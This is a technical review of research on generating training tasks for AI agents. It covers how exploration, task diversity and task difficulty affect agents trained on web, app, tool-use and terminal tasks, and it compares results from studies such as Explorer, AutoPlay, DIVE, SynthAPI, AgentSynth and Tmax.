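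It is also unclear whether OS-Genesis produced more varied tasks than self-instruct, because the result depends on which model rated them. GPT-4.1 gave OS-Genesis a diversity score of 83 and GPT-5.1 gave it 65, while both gave self-instruct 69. Explorer scored 54 with GPT-4.1 and 46 with GPT-5.1. Wang, Liang and colleagues report the GPT-4.1 scores for OS-Genesis and Explorer in their text and the GPT-5.1 scores in their main table.

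### Why did Explorer make the agent worse?

In this comparison, training on Explorer's data roughly halved Qwen's success rate on WebArena. But the method worked in the original study, where Pahuja and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on about 30,000 trajectories. The model's success rate on Mind2Web-Live, a test of 83 tasks on live websites, rose from 14.5% to 19.3%, a gain of four tasks. A smaller model, Phi-3.5V, improved from 2.4% to 18.1%. On MiniWoB++, a set of simple exercises on single pages, the Qwen agent rose from 37.0% to 53.3%.

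The two studies used Explorer in very different ways:

| | Original study | SynthAgent comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks came from | 49,000 web addresses | 5 WebArena sites |
| Model generating the data | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
| At a login page | The agent stopped | The agent could log in |
| Average trajectory | 7.7 steps, successful attempts only | 20.5 steps |
| Attempts judged successful | About 54% | 30.5% |
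| Agent before fine-tuning | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |

In the comparison, the model using Explorer changed each task an average of 8.6 times, and 68.3% of attempts ran out of steps. SynthAgent changed its tasks only twice on average. Wang, Liang and colleagues inspected the trajectories and concluded that the problem came from Explorer's design, not from a mistake in their code.

They may be right about long tasks on complex sites, but in the original study, Pahuja and colleagues used a verifier to select successful trajectories and then removed those with more than two scrolling actions. Wang, Liang and colleagues blame the poor score on overlong trajectories, which suggests that many unfinished attempts remained in their training data.

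Explorer's main problem seems to have been its trajectories rather than its tasks. GPT-5.1 rated the quality of its tasks at 73.1, slightly above SynthAgent's 72.6, but rated its trajectories at 36.4, against 82.6 for SynthAgent's. Even when a task is good, an agent learns to take unnecessary steps if the trajectory it imitates contains them.

### Does wider exploration help?

In the AutoPlay study, Ramrakhya and colleagues tested the effect of exploration more directly. They kept the same agent and verifier but varied how a model wrote the tasks. Each method produced 5,000 Android tasks, which the agent attempted. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the agent's successful trajectories. Before this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 19.5% on AndroidWorld.

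| Task generator | Generated tasks completed | Trained agent on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, no exploration | 21.3% | 28.8% |
| Exploration in the style of Explorer | 56.4% | 21.6% |
| AutoPlay without guidelines | 43.5% | 26.7% |
| AutoPlay | 46.0% | 38.2% |

The Explorer-style method produced the most feasible tasks but the weakest trained agent. It built long tasks by joining short, easy goals, which Ramrakhya and colleagues say made the tasks less diverse and too easy. Together with SynthAgent's experiment, in which varied tasks were of limited use because many were infeasible, this result suggests that training tasks need to be both feasible and varied.

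Exploration also needed guidelines. AutoPlay without guidelines did no better than guidelines without exploration. Even after an agent has explored a calendar app, a model can write ten tasks that are all about appointments. The guidelines specify different types of task, and exploration supplies the details that make those tasks possible.

Some of AutoPlay's advantage over the method without exploration could come from more training data, since AutoPlay had about 2,300 successful trajectories and the other method had about 1,070. But the amount of data can't explain the whole pattern, because the Explorer-style method had the most, about 2,800. All the methods used apps that also appear in AndroidWorld, so the results show the value of exploring apps that the agent will later use.

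The completion rates are only a rough measure of feasibility, because they also depend on the agent attempting the tasks. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) tested different agents on tasks generated for WebArena's sites. Gemini 3 Pro completed 69% to 85% of the tasks, depending on the site, while the weaker Gemini 3 Flash completed 17% to 53%. Some of the tasks that AutoPlay's agent failed were probably feasible too.

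AutoSurfer provides further evidence that exploring a website widely produces better tasks. On four WebArena sites, Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded on 24.23% of test tasks after training on AutoSurfer's tasks, compared with 19.59% for SynthAgent's and 13.40% for OS-Genesis's. The difference from SynthAgent is nine tasks out of 194. AutoSurfer's tasks were also more diverse, as measured by the average distance between embeddings, scoring 0.7774 while SynthAgent's and OS-Genesis's both scored 0.7459. But those two led to quite different success rates despite their equal diversity scores, so this measure alone can't explain the results.

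AutoSurfer may also have had more training data, because its limit was 1,000 tasks per site before refinement, twice SynthAgent's. The exploration itself made worse training data than attempts at the refined tasks. On the Reddit-style forum, the model that Faisal and colleagues trained on raw exploration data solved 3 of 26 test tasks, while the one they trained on the attempts solved 9. The exploring agent never scrolled, for example, and often took detours that didn't belong in a solution. In one trajectory for viewing a post's comments, it first wrote a comment and a reply.

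### Using exploration to check results

Exploration can also produce information that helps verify task attempts. In the system by Lù and Reddy, a model takes on one of 250 invented user profiles and explores a site, then writes two tasks with notes on the expected results, such as a new file with a particular name in a code repository. Another agent attempts each task on a freshly reset copy of the site without seeing the notes, and a judge uses them to decide whether it succeeded. Explorer can't separate exploration from the attempt in this way, because the model writes the final task to fit what the agent has already done.

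The judge accepted 2,322 of 3,000 trajectories, and training on them raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model from 31.0% to 41.5% on WebArena. A strong teacher and careful filtering also contributed to that gain, so we can't tell how much of it came from exploration.

Exploration is less necessary when researchers can inspect all of a site's data, as they can with the websites used in *WebFactory* (2026). Before writing a question about a café's weekend opening hours, for example, the system checks that the hours are in the data and works out which pages lead to them. This prevents questions about missing pages or information.

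The stored summaries that Awadallah and colleagues use for Fara-1.5 can become outdated on live sites, and a model still has to guess at anything the summaries leave out. For safety, Explorer stops at logins and payment pages, and AutoSurfer avoids payments and account changes, so those parts of a site remain poorly covered.

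## Does a more diverse set of tasks train a better agent?

A more diverse set of tasks usually trains a better agent if it adds new tools and includes enough tasks for each. Agents that practise with tools from several fields cope better with unfamiliar tools than agents that get the same amount of practice in one field. Adding more tasks for the same few tools helps less and less. Most of the controlled evidence comes from agents that call tools rather than agents that click through websites, although Bai and colleagues tried removing domains from WebGym's training tasks.

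### What a fair test requires

To isolate the effect of diversity, researchers need two sets of tasks that differ in coverage but are equally large and equally hard. The same teacher should produce the trajectories for both sets, and both agents should train for the same length of time. The tasks also have to be feasible, as the SynthAgent experiments suggested. The test should be out-of-distribution, because if it closely resembles the narrower set, training on that set alone may be the best preparation. Each study below misses at least one of these conditions, most often equal difficulty.

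"Diversity" can also mean several things. For flight requests, researchers could vary:

- the wording, by asking for the same flight formally or casually
- the goal, by asking the agent to change a booking instead of finding a flight
- the tools, by adding a seat map or a currency converter
- the environment, by moving to another airline with different pages and bookings

The evidence that diversity helps is strongest for tools. Good evidence also supports varying the data inside an environment, and more goals help up to a point. The effect of adding whole environments is harder to assess because a new environment usually brings new tools. None of the experiments below isolates the effect of wording.

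### Running the tools before writing the task

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DIVE*, built a generator around 373 working tools. A tool here is a function that the agent calls by name, such as one that looks up a drug's tablet strengths. Four of the tools are general, including web search and code execution, and the rest cover finance, medicine, biology and academic research. The generator uses the tools first and writes the task afterwards:

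1. A program picks a starting subject, such as a particular drug, along with 15 to 50 suitable tools and three to five example questions from existing tests.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 investigates the subject with up to six tool calls, and the program saves the results.
3. Claude writes a question and an answer that the results support.
4. Claude investigates further, starting from that question, and uses what it finds to make the question harder. There are three rounds of investigating and writing in all.

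One of the resulting tasks asks the agent to identify a diabetes drug from its classification codes and then calculate the difference between its two tablet strengths. The drug is ertugliflozin, and the difference is 10 mg. Because the answer comes from real tool results, an agent with the same tools should be able to find it.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, as the teacher. From a pool of 114,000 tasks, they collected 48,000 trajectories with the right answer and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model, on them. They then applied GRPO to 3,200 tasks that the fine-tuned model solved between one and five times in eight attempts. On nine out-of-distribution tests, the model's scores rose by an average of 16 points after fine-tuning and 22 points after both stages. These gains show that the whole method works, but they don't measure how much task diversity contributed.

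### More tools or more data?

To test this, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B on training sets that differed in size and in the tools they covered. The table gives the average of ten scores from the nine tests, along with the individual scores for MedAgentBench, which involves working with patients' medical records, and GAIA, which mostly tests general web research.

| Training tasks | Trajectories | Average | MedAgentBench | GAIA |
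|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.2 | 38.4 | 22.4 |
| Web research, 2 tools | 12,000 | 21.5 | 22.9 | 38.1 |
| Web research, 2 tools | 48,000 | 22.7 | 29.7 | 47.8 |
| Finance, 174 tools | 12,000 | 21.9 | 38.8 | 32.0 |
| Finance, 174 tools | 48,000 | 27.0 | 42.0 | 47.0 |
| Four fields, 373 tools | 12,000 | 29.9 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| Four fields, 373 tools | 48,000 | 31.8 | 50.2 | 50.5 |

The four-field agent trained on 12,000 trajectories did better overall than the web-research agent trained on 48,000. It led by 18 points on MedAgentBench and by 13 on a test of financial analysis. But on the four tests of general web research, it led by at most 2.7 points, and on one it tied. Practice with hundreds of specialised tools apparently helps little when a task mainly requires searching and reading.

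Training only on web research also made the agent worse on some benchmarks. Its MedAgentBench score fell from 38.4 to 29.7 even with the larger data set, and its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, fell from 10.8 to 4.2.

The comparison with finance is fairer because the same generator produced both sets. The four-field agent trained on 12,000 trajectories beat the finance agent trained on 48,000 on nine of the ten scores and trailed it by 0.1 points on the other.

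"A quarter of the data" overstates the result, though. Every agent trained for 300 steps with a batch size of 64, or 19,200 examples if each item in a batch is one trajectory. An agent with 12,000 trajectories would then train on each one about 1.6 times, while an agent with 48,000 would train on fewer than half of them. The experiment therefore compares 12,000 different trajectories with about 19,000. The result still favors diversity, but it doesn't show how well the agents with larger sets would have done with longer training.

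Some of the example questions came from GAIA and two other tests that appear in the results, so the training tasks may resemble those tests, although the generator saw only the questions and not the answers. This concern doesn't apply to the tests with specialised tools, where the gains over web research were largest.

### Variety or relevance?

A broad set of tasks is more likely to include something close to the test, so it can help even if variety itself doesn't. On MedAgentBench, for example, the medical tools were what mattered. An agent trained on 12,000 trajectories with only those tools scored 47.1, almost the same as the 47.6 from training on all four fields.

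Practice in one field seems to help in others, so relevance doesn't explain everything. Chen and colleagues also sorted their tests into six groups. Averaged over these groups, agents trained on a single field scored between 20.2 and 22.6, while the four-field agent scored 26.4 with the same number of trajectories. Picking the best single-field agent for each group after seeing the results would raise the average only to 24.3. The four-field agent beat the best single-field agent on the financial research tests in particular. However, each comparison used one small model, and the training sets were not matched for difficulty.

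New tools also raised the average score more than new combinations of old ones. Each finance task came with its own selection from the same 174 tools, so a larger set of tasks contained more combinations. Increasing the finance trajectories from 12,000 to 24,000 raised the average score by 3.1 points, the next 12,000 raised it by 1.3, and the last 12,000 by 0.7. When the researchers instead added a new field with each additional 12,000 trajectories, the average reached 31.8, compared with 27.0 for finance alone.

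This generator's later tasks were both more varied and harder, so a benefit from extra rounds of writing could come from either change. Between the first and third rounds, the share of tools used in a sample of tasks rose from 58% to 92%, while GPT-OSS-120B's pass rate fell from 67% to 41%.

Chen and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning amplifies the benefit of diversity. Reinforcement learning added 4.6 points on average for agents trained on one field, 3.5 for two and 5.6 for four. This is weak evidence, because the gain didn't rise steadily with the number of fields, and the number of reinforcement-learning tasks also grew, from 800 to 3,200.

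### Dividing a fixed number of tasks

Anyone generating tasks on a budget has to decide whether to build more environments or write more tasks for the existing ones. Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple tested this in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), using a generator called SynthAPI. It produces "apps", each a database with functions that read or change it. A shopping app, for instance, stores products, carts and orders, and has functions to search the products or place an order. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 64 apps with 10,472 functions in total.

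For each task, Gemini writes the request, a starting database, a program that checks the result and another program that solves the task. The system keeps the task only if the check fails at the start and passes after the solution has run, so every task is feasible. The total number of tasks is

$$N = A \times T \times S$$

where $A$ is the number of apps, $T$ the number of different requests per app, and $S$ the number of starting databases per request. For example, a request to buy a red mug can be repeated in shops that stock different products. A fourth setting, $D$, controls how much irrelevant data each database contains. With $D=1$ it has only what the task needs, and each increase adds a further batch of distracting records. $D$ makes tasks more complex without changing how many there are.

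GLM-5.2, a much larger model, supplied one successful trajectory per task. Szot and colleagues trained 849 agents, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, on different combinations of the four settings. They tested the agents on four new SynthAPI apps and on AppWorld, a separate test in which an agent uses everyday apps such as messaging and music. The combined score runs from 0 for the untrained model to 1 for the best result any trained model achieved. The study comes closer than *DIVE* to a fair test because it used one generator, one teacher and a fixed number of tasks. But each new app adds both new tools and a new kind of database, so the study can't separate their effects.

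The best division depended on the number of tasks. For the 9-billion-parameter model, 8 apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks, but 64 apps were clearly best from 4,096 tasks upwards. Similarly, one starting database per request was best up to about 512 tasks, two up to 4,096, and four beyond that. Adding plenty of distracting data also helped most when there were many tasks.

The early advantage of fewer apps makes sense if an agent needs a minimum amount of practice with an app before it learns anything useful. Spreading 64 tasks over 64 apps gives the agent only one task per app.

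### What the fitted formula predicts

Szot and colleagues summarised the results with a formula for the combined score:

$$\hat{P} = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A\,S\,D)\big)\;\sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu}$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first factor is a ceiling that rises with the number of apps, the number of databases and the amount of distracting data. The second factor is the share of that ceiling the agent reaches, and this share depends on the number of requests per app. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the fitted values are $c_0=-0.25$, $c_A=0.236$, $b_0=-0.41$, $b_T=0.495$ and $\nu=1.46$.

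With one database per request and $D=2$, these values give the following predictions:

| Total tasks | Apps × requests per app | Ceiling | Share reached | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 × 64 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 512 | 64 × 8 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4,096 | 8 × 512 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 64 × 64 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The agent gets enough practice with 64 apps to benefit from their higher ceiling when it trains on 4,096 tasks, but not when it trains on 512. Returns on additional requests fall quickly. An agent reaches 65% of its ceiling with 8 requests per app, 94% with 128, and only 98% with 1,024.

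The formula gives apps, databases and distracting data the same coefficient, so doubling any one of them has the same predicted effect, and the formula can't be used to tell which helped most. Distracting data has a practical advantage, since increasing it doesn't require more tasks or trajectories.

To test the formula, the researchers fitted it without the quarter of the runs that used the most computing power, then used it to predict those runs. The average error was 0.029, compared with 0.171 for a formula that used only the total number of tasks. This is strong evidence that the make-up of the data matters as well as its size. However, the fitted values vary widely between models. The exponent $\nu$ is 20 for the smallest model and 0.05 for the largest, so no single set of fitted values describes them all.

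In SimSAT, another synthetic data set with 50 apps, the advantage also shifted from fewer apps to more as the number of tasks grew. With up to 512 tasks, agents trained on 32 apps generally did worse than those trained on 8 or 16, but with 1,024 tasks they did better than those trained on 16.

### How large is the gain?

Szot and colleagues also compared two sets of 32,768 tasks each. One had 32 apps with 1,024 requests each. The other had 64 apps with 128 requests each, four databases per request and more distracting data. On AppWorld's harder tasks, the more varied set raised the score from 38.4% to 45.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 53.0% to 56.2% for the 9-billion one. For the 27-billion model, the scores were nearly equal, at 73.8% and 74.1%.

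AppWorld helped determine the formula, so two other tests that played no part in it are better evidence. On these, models trained on the more varied set scored 1.2 to 3.9 points higher than those trained on the less varied one, depending on the test and the model. But training on the more varied set didn't always improve a model's score. On ASTRA-Bench, which tests personal-assistant tasks, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 80.2% without this training, 79.3% with the more varied set and 77.3% with the less varied one.

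These gains are much smaller than the difference *DIVE* found between training on web research and training on four fields, probably because the less varied set here was already broad. It had 32 apps, and a typical app has 144 functions, whereas the web-research agent in *DIVE* had two tools.

More data can still help a great deal once a set of tasks is diverse. Training the 9-billion-parameter model on all 458,752 SynthAPI tasks, with four passes through the data, raised its AppWorld score from 56.2% to 77.0%. That gain of about 21 points came from more tasks and more training together, and it is much larger than the 3 points gained by choosing a better mixture.

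### Mixing existing data sets

Researchers can also get variety by combining data that other groups have produced. Song, Ramaneti and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Data Protocol*, converted 13 data sets into a common format of actions and observations. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on Go-Browse, a set of trajectories from website exploration, and another on a mixture of Go-Browse, Mind2Web and two other collections of web data. The agent trained on Go-Browse alone completed 16.0% of WebArena's tasks, and the one trained on the mixture completed 20.1%.

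Diversity may have little to do with this gain. The mixture had about 20,000 examples, roughly twice as many as Go-Browse's 9,500. It also added about 4,200 trajectories from WebArena's own sites, which gave the agent more practice on the sites in the test. In earlier work, the same model scored 21.7% after training on Go-Browse alone, with different software connecting it to the browser. Changing that software made a bigger difference than mixing the data.

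Song and colleagues did compare training sets with equal numbers of examples, but for fixing software bugs. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-8B scored 16.6% after training on a mixture of about 30,000 examples without web data, and 11.0% after training on SWE-smith, a single set of bug-fixing trajectories. SWE-smith has only about 5,000 trajectories, so Song and colleagues repeated them to reach 30,000. The number of training examples therefore can't explain the difference, but the mixture still contained more distinct examples, including bug fixes from other sources.

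Combining sources doesn't help if none of them is relevant. Qwen3-8B scored 0.2% on the same test when trained on a mixture of two general coding data sets, compared with 11.0% when trained on SWE-smith alone.

### Counting tasks and counting environments

A large number of tasks can come from relatively few environments. In *AGENTMERCURY*, Jeong and Yoon (2026) first generate an artificial company with its own databases, tools and business rules, then write tasks for it. Their training set has 43,300 tasks from 4,326 companies, about ten per company. An agent could practise on all ten tasks from one company and still know only that company's records and rules.

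The number of companies can also be misleading. The 4,326 companies use 842 tools in total but only 148 different combinations of software services, so on average about 29 companies share each combination. Whether this collection has 43,300, 4,326 or 148 different things to practise on depends on what the agent needs to learn. A new company with familiar software is useful practice if the hard part is finding the right record, but if the hard part is learning new software, 148 is the most informative count.

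Reinforcement learning on only 3,200 of the tasks raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 12.3 to 15.7 on a test of business tasks and from 45.9 to 56.0 on a mathematics competition. Jeong and Yoon attribute such gains partly to the diversity of the companies. But these gains are relative to the untrained model, not to a model trained on tasks from fewer companies. Some of the gain in mathematics could also have come from better control of answer length, since the share of responses that reached the length limit fell substantially during training.

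### Where diversity made little difference

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on ten kinds of optimisation problem, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Its average score on five tests of logic, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions rose from 50.4 to 53.6, but a copy trained only on mathematics problems reached 53.9. This result is a reason for caution about their conclusion that diverse tasks matter more than a large amount of data.

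Two of the five tests are in mathematics, which might have favored the copy trained on mathematics. But the two copies were also close on the other three tests, where the optimisation copy averaged 53.7 and the mathematics copy 53.4. Adding the ten types of optimisation task to the mathematics data raised the average across all five tests by 0.3 points, to 54.2. These tasks are self-contained puzzles without tools or websites, so the result may not carry over to agents.

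The training method made far more difference. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a larger model's solutions to the same ten kinds of problem, its average score fell from 50.4 to 38.4, so the variety of tasks did not stop it from losing abilities it already had.

Training in a single environment can also make an agent worse in others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained agents with reinforcement learning in one text-based environment at a time and tested them in others. The four environments were an online shop, simulated household chores, simulated science experiments and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the agent did worse in the unfamiliar environment than it had before the training.

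Similarity poorly predicted which training environment did the least damage. The science experiments resemble the household chores, but training on the chores lowered the science score from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training on Sokoban lowered it only to 13.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that environments preserve other abilities better if they present a lot of information and require long plans, but with only four environments, this is still largely a hypothesis.

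They didn't train on several environments at once with reinforcement learning, so the study shows the harm from narrow training but doesn't test a mixture directly. The closest they came was supervised fine-tuning beforehand on data from every environment except Sokoban. This helped protect the abilities it covered. Later training on Sokoban reduced the shopping score by 11%, compared with 56% without the fine-tuning. But the Sokoban score fell by about a third after training on shopping or chores, whereas it had risen slightly without the fine-tuning.

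Liu and colleagues also found a way to reduce the damage without new tasks. In half of the attempts, they added irrelevant text to what the agent observed, such as the color of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. The goals and available actions stayed the same. Overall performance in unfamiliar environments improved in all six comparisons, by 6% to 43% in relative terms, although all but one of the individual scores stayed below the agent's starting level. Distracting records had a similar benefit in SynthAPI. Diverse tasks may therefore help partly by giving an agent practice at ignoring irrelevant information, which researchers can provide much more easily by adding distractions than by creating new environments.

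## How hard should generated tasks be?

When reinforcement learning compares several attempts at a task, the task is useful if the agent succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. Tasks of widely varying difficulty meet this condition, so a generator doesn't need to hit one exact level. It is less clear whether the harder of these tasks train better agents. The answer depends partly on the training method, and researchers have rarely varied difficulty alone.

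### Three measures of difficulty

The pass rate, the number of steps and the number of requirements often give different rankings of task difficulty. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared several sets of tasks for terminal agents, which work by typing commands. Gemini 3 Flash took about 15 turns per attempt on both Endless Terminals and TerminalTraj, but it succeeded in 92% of attempts on Endless Terminals and only 54% on TerminalTraj. Its success rate on SWE-Smith was also 54%, although attempts took about 41 turns.

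WebGym counts the facts that a correct result must satisfy, but this measure can also mislead. One task asks for the recommended daily amount of food for an adult British Shorthair cat of a given weight and activity level. It has five facts, though an agent might find the answer in a single table. A long calculation counts as one fact, because the model is prompted not to split calculations into steps. The count does reflect the amount of work, but only loosely. Bai and colleagues found that tasks with seven or more facts took 11.9 steps on average, against 7.8 for tasks with one to three.

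A generator can control the number of steps or requirements when it writes a task. The pass rate is known only after an agent has attempted the task several times, and it changes as the agent improves. Some studies described earlier used other measures. Szot and colleagues added distracting data, and OpenWebVoyager's difficulty-guided sampling used each website's success rate.

### When a task gives a learning signal

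GRPO gets no signal from a task if all the attempts succeed or all of them fail. Suppose an agent completes a task with probability $p$ and makes $k$ independent attempts. They all succeed with probability $p^k$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability of a mixed result is therefore

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

*PATS* (2026) derives this formula for agent training and shows that the probability is highest at $p = 0.5$. Some values are:

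| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed result, 8 attempts | Chance of a mixed result, 32 attempts | Average successes in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 7.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 7.9 |

*Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) points out that with eight attempts, the chance of a mixed result is at least one half for any pass rate between about 0.08 and 0.92. There is therefore little reason to rewrite a task just to move its pass rate from 0.3 to 0.5, and *PATS* warns against treating the formula as a rule that every task should have a 50% success rate. More attempts widen the useful range, but 32 attempts take four times as much compute as eight.

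The formula treats very easy and very hard tasks alike, but very hard ones are more worrying. If every attempt succeeds, the agent can at least do the task reliably, as *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) notes. If every attempt fails, there is no successful behaviour to reinforce, and at a pass rate of 0.01 an agent needs 100 attempts on average to succeed once. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two training methods and found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems with no successful attempt and the model's relative test score. This doesn't establish that the failed problems caused the low scores, since a weaker model would also fail more problems.

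Tasks near the hard end of the range give a training signal that is noisier as well as rarer. If one attempt in eight succeeds, GRPO gives it a score of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. If four succeed, the scores are +1 and −1. A lone success thus has a large influence on training, even if it includes pointless clicks or a lucky guess. With four successes, such accidents partly cancel out. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that the variance of the average over successful attempts is inversely proportional to their number.

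### Training on successes alone

Methods that train the agent to imitate its own successful attempts favor easy tasks much more than GRPO does. If the agent completes a task in all eight attempts, these methods gain eight training examples, while the task provides no training signal for GRPO.

Suppose half the tasks have a pass rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. With eight attempts per task, GRPO gets both successes and failures on about 57% of the tasks in each half. With success-only training, nine out of ten examples come from the easier tasks, so the agent mostly practises what it can already do. This can make it more reliable, but it won't learn much about the harder tasks. Bai and colleagues use success-only training for WebGym, which affects how to interpret their results on difficulty.

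The training method can make a large difference even when the tasks are the same. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on generated tasks that involve calculation with tools. Imitating successful attempts raised its success rate from 20.3% to 31.8%, while reinforcement learning with fresh attempts raised it to as much as 43.2%. Part of that advantage probably came from collecting new attempts as the agent improved, not just from learning from failures. Reinforcement learning was also less stable. When the agent was trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO without careful tuning, its success rate suddenly fell to zero near the end of training.

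Training on failed attempts can help if a much stronger model made them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 32.2% across four environments when trained on all of a 70-billion-parameter Llama's attempts, compared with 27.8% when trained only on the successful ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the failures contained useful reasoning about mistakes, though including them also gave the student more data. Tasks too hard for the teacher may therefore still have some value in distillation.

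### Building hard tasks from easy ones

It is difficult to write a hard task and also show that it is feasible. Keeping only the tasks that an agent has completed tends to remove the hardest ones. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by joining easy tasks into harder ones.

The generator works on a simulated desktop with ordinary applications. GPT-4.1 proposes a simple task based on the screen and a randomly chosen persona. An agent attempts the task in at most ten steps, and a verifier checks the result. If the agent completed only part of the task, a model rewrites it to match what the agent did. GPT-4.1 then proposes a follow-up task that builds on the current state of the desktop. Finally, a model merges the completed subtasks into one request, whose difficulty level, from 1 to 6, rises with the number of subtasks merged.

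The agent that produced the solution received one simple instruction at a time. An agent that attempts the merged task has to work out the intermediate steps itself, so the task is harder to solve than it was to create. From level 1 to level 6, the average task grows from 5 to 45 steps and from 1.2 to 3.3 applications. An agent at level 6 also has to use information from about 18 steps earlier, compared with 2 at level 1. Each trajectory with five follow-up subtasks cost about $0.60.

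Xie and colleagues compared this method with directly asking the model for a long task. The table shows how often their agent produced a full solution, and how often a separate agent based on GPT-5.1 completed the tasks that had one.

| How the tasks were made | Full solution found | Success of the GPT-5.1 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly, 5–10 actions | 64% | 60% |
| Written directly, 10–20 actions | 33% | 51% |
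| Written directly, 20–30 actions | 11% | 48% |
| AgentSynth, level 1 | 65% | 62% |
| AgentSynth, level 3 | 57% | 20% |
| AgentSynth, level 6 | 52% | 14% |

When the researchers asked directly for tasks of 20 to 30 actions, they had to discard 89% of them, and the rest were not especially hard. Even at level 6, about half of AgentSynth's tasks had a solution, and few were easy. The comparison somewhat overstates AgentSynth's advantage, because its level 6 tasks are longer than any the researchers requested directly.

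Much of the added difficulty of chained tasks may come from having more chances to fail. If the GPT-5.1 agent completed each subtask independently with probability 0.62, it would complete three in a row 24% of the time and six in a row 6% of the time. The actual figures were 20% and 14%. The chained tasks therefore weren't clearly harder than expected from the subtask success rate, even though the merged request left out the intermediate instructions.

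People completed 70% of 20 sampled level 6 tasks, so most of those tasks are feasible. In a separate check of 100 tasks across all levels, people judged 91% feasible and realistic. Verification is a bigger concern at high levels, where real successes are rare. The verifier wrongly accepted 12% of near misses, such as a file saved under almost the right name.

o4-mini, used without the additional planning software that the GPT-5.1 agent had, fell from 18% at level 1 to 4% at level 6. For such an agent, eight attempts at a typical level 6 task would usually all fail, so it would be better to begin with level 1 and add subtasks as it improves. Xie and colleagues didn't train an agent on their tasks, however, so we don't know whether chained tasks make better training data than separate ones.

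### Setting difficulty in advance

Ivison and colleagues trained agents on tasks with controlled difficulty. Their generator, Tmax, draws values for nine attributes before Gemini 3 Pro writes a terminal task. Two of them set the task's complexity. One sets its length, from a few commands to a workflow of 30 to 60, and the other sets whether it requires only shell commands or also programming and system services. The remaining attributes cover the subject, the skills, the programming language, the persona, the type of input file and the type of test.

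Another way to adjust difficulty is to change the type of test. A test can set a threshold, such as 95% accuracy for a classifier, instead of requiring an exact answer, and raising the threshold makes the task harder. Other tests run the agent's program on many random inputs, or check that a filter blocks harmful files and leaves harmless ones alone.

Ivison and colleagues used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen 3.5 9B on Tmax and on other task sets. The table shows the results on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of terminal agents, alongside how difficult each training set was for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers measured difficulty with eight attempts at each of 250 tasks per set.

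| Training tasks | Gemini's successful attempts | Tasks Gemini solved at least once | Trained agent, Terminal-Bench Lite | Trained agent, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 49.4% | 20.5% |
| Endless Terminals | 92% | 95% | 62.0% | 28.4% |
| TermiGen | 57% | 66% | 54.7% | 21.2% |
| SWE-Smith | 54% | 72% | 60.2% | 27.3% |
| TerminalTraj | 54% | 65% | 52.5% | 15.9% |
| Tmax | 49% | 60% | 65.6% | 29.6% |
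| CLI-Gym | 41% | 55% | 61.6% | 24.6% |

Tmax gave the best results, but difficulty alone doesn't explain them. Endless Terminals, by far the easiest set for Gemini, came second of these six on both tests, while the hardest, CLI-Gym, did no better. SWE-Smith and TerminalTraj had the same pass rate but produced very different agents. Tmax led Endless Terminals by 3.6 percentage points on one test and 1.2 on the other, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

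That lead also depended on repairing the tests. The researchers generated 14,601 tasks and used GPT 5.6 Sol to check them for faults. It flagged 76.4% for tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9% for leaving the answer or the tests where the agent could find them. Repairing or removing the faulty tasks left 13,565. Training on the unrepaired set gave 59.8% and 27.3%, slightly below the results for Endless Terminals. Weak tests also distort the pass rate, since a hard task looks easy if a wrong solution can pass.

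A mix of easy and very hard tasks can produce an average pass rate near 50%. Gemini averaged 49% on the Tmax tasks, but it solved only 60% of them at least once in eight attempts. It would have solved almost all of them if each had a 49% pass rate. On the tasks it did solve, it succeeded in about 82% of attempts. Many tasks were therefore either fairly easy for Gemini or too hard for it to solve, a split that Ivison and colleagues had set out to avoid.

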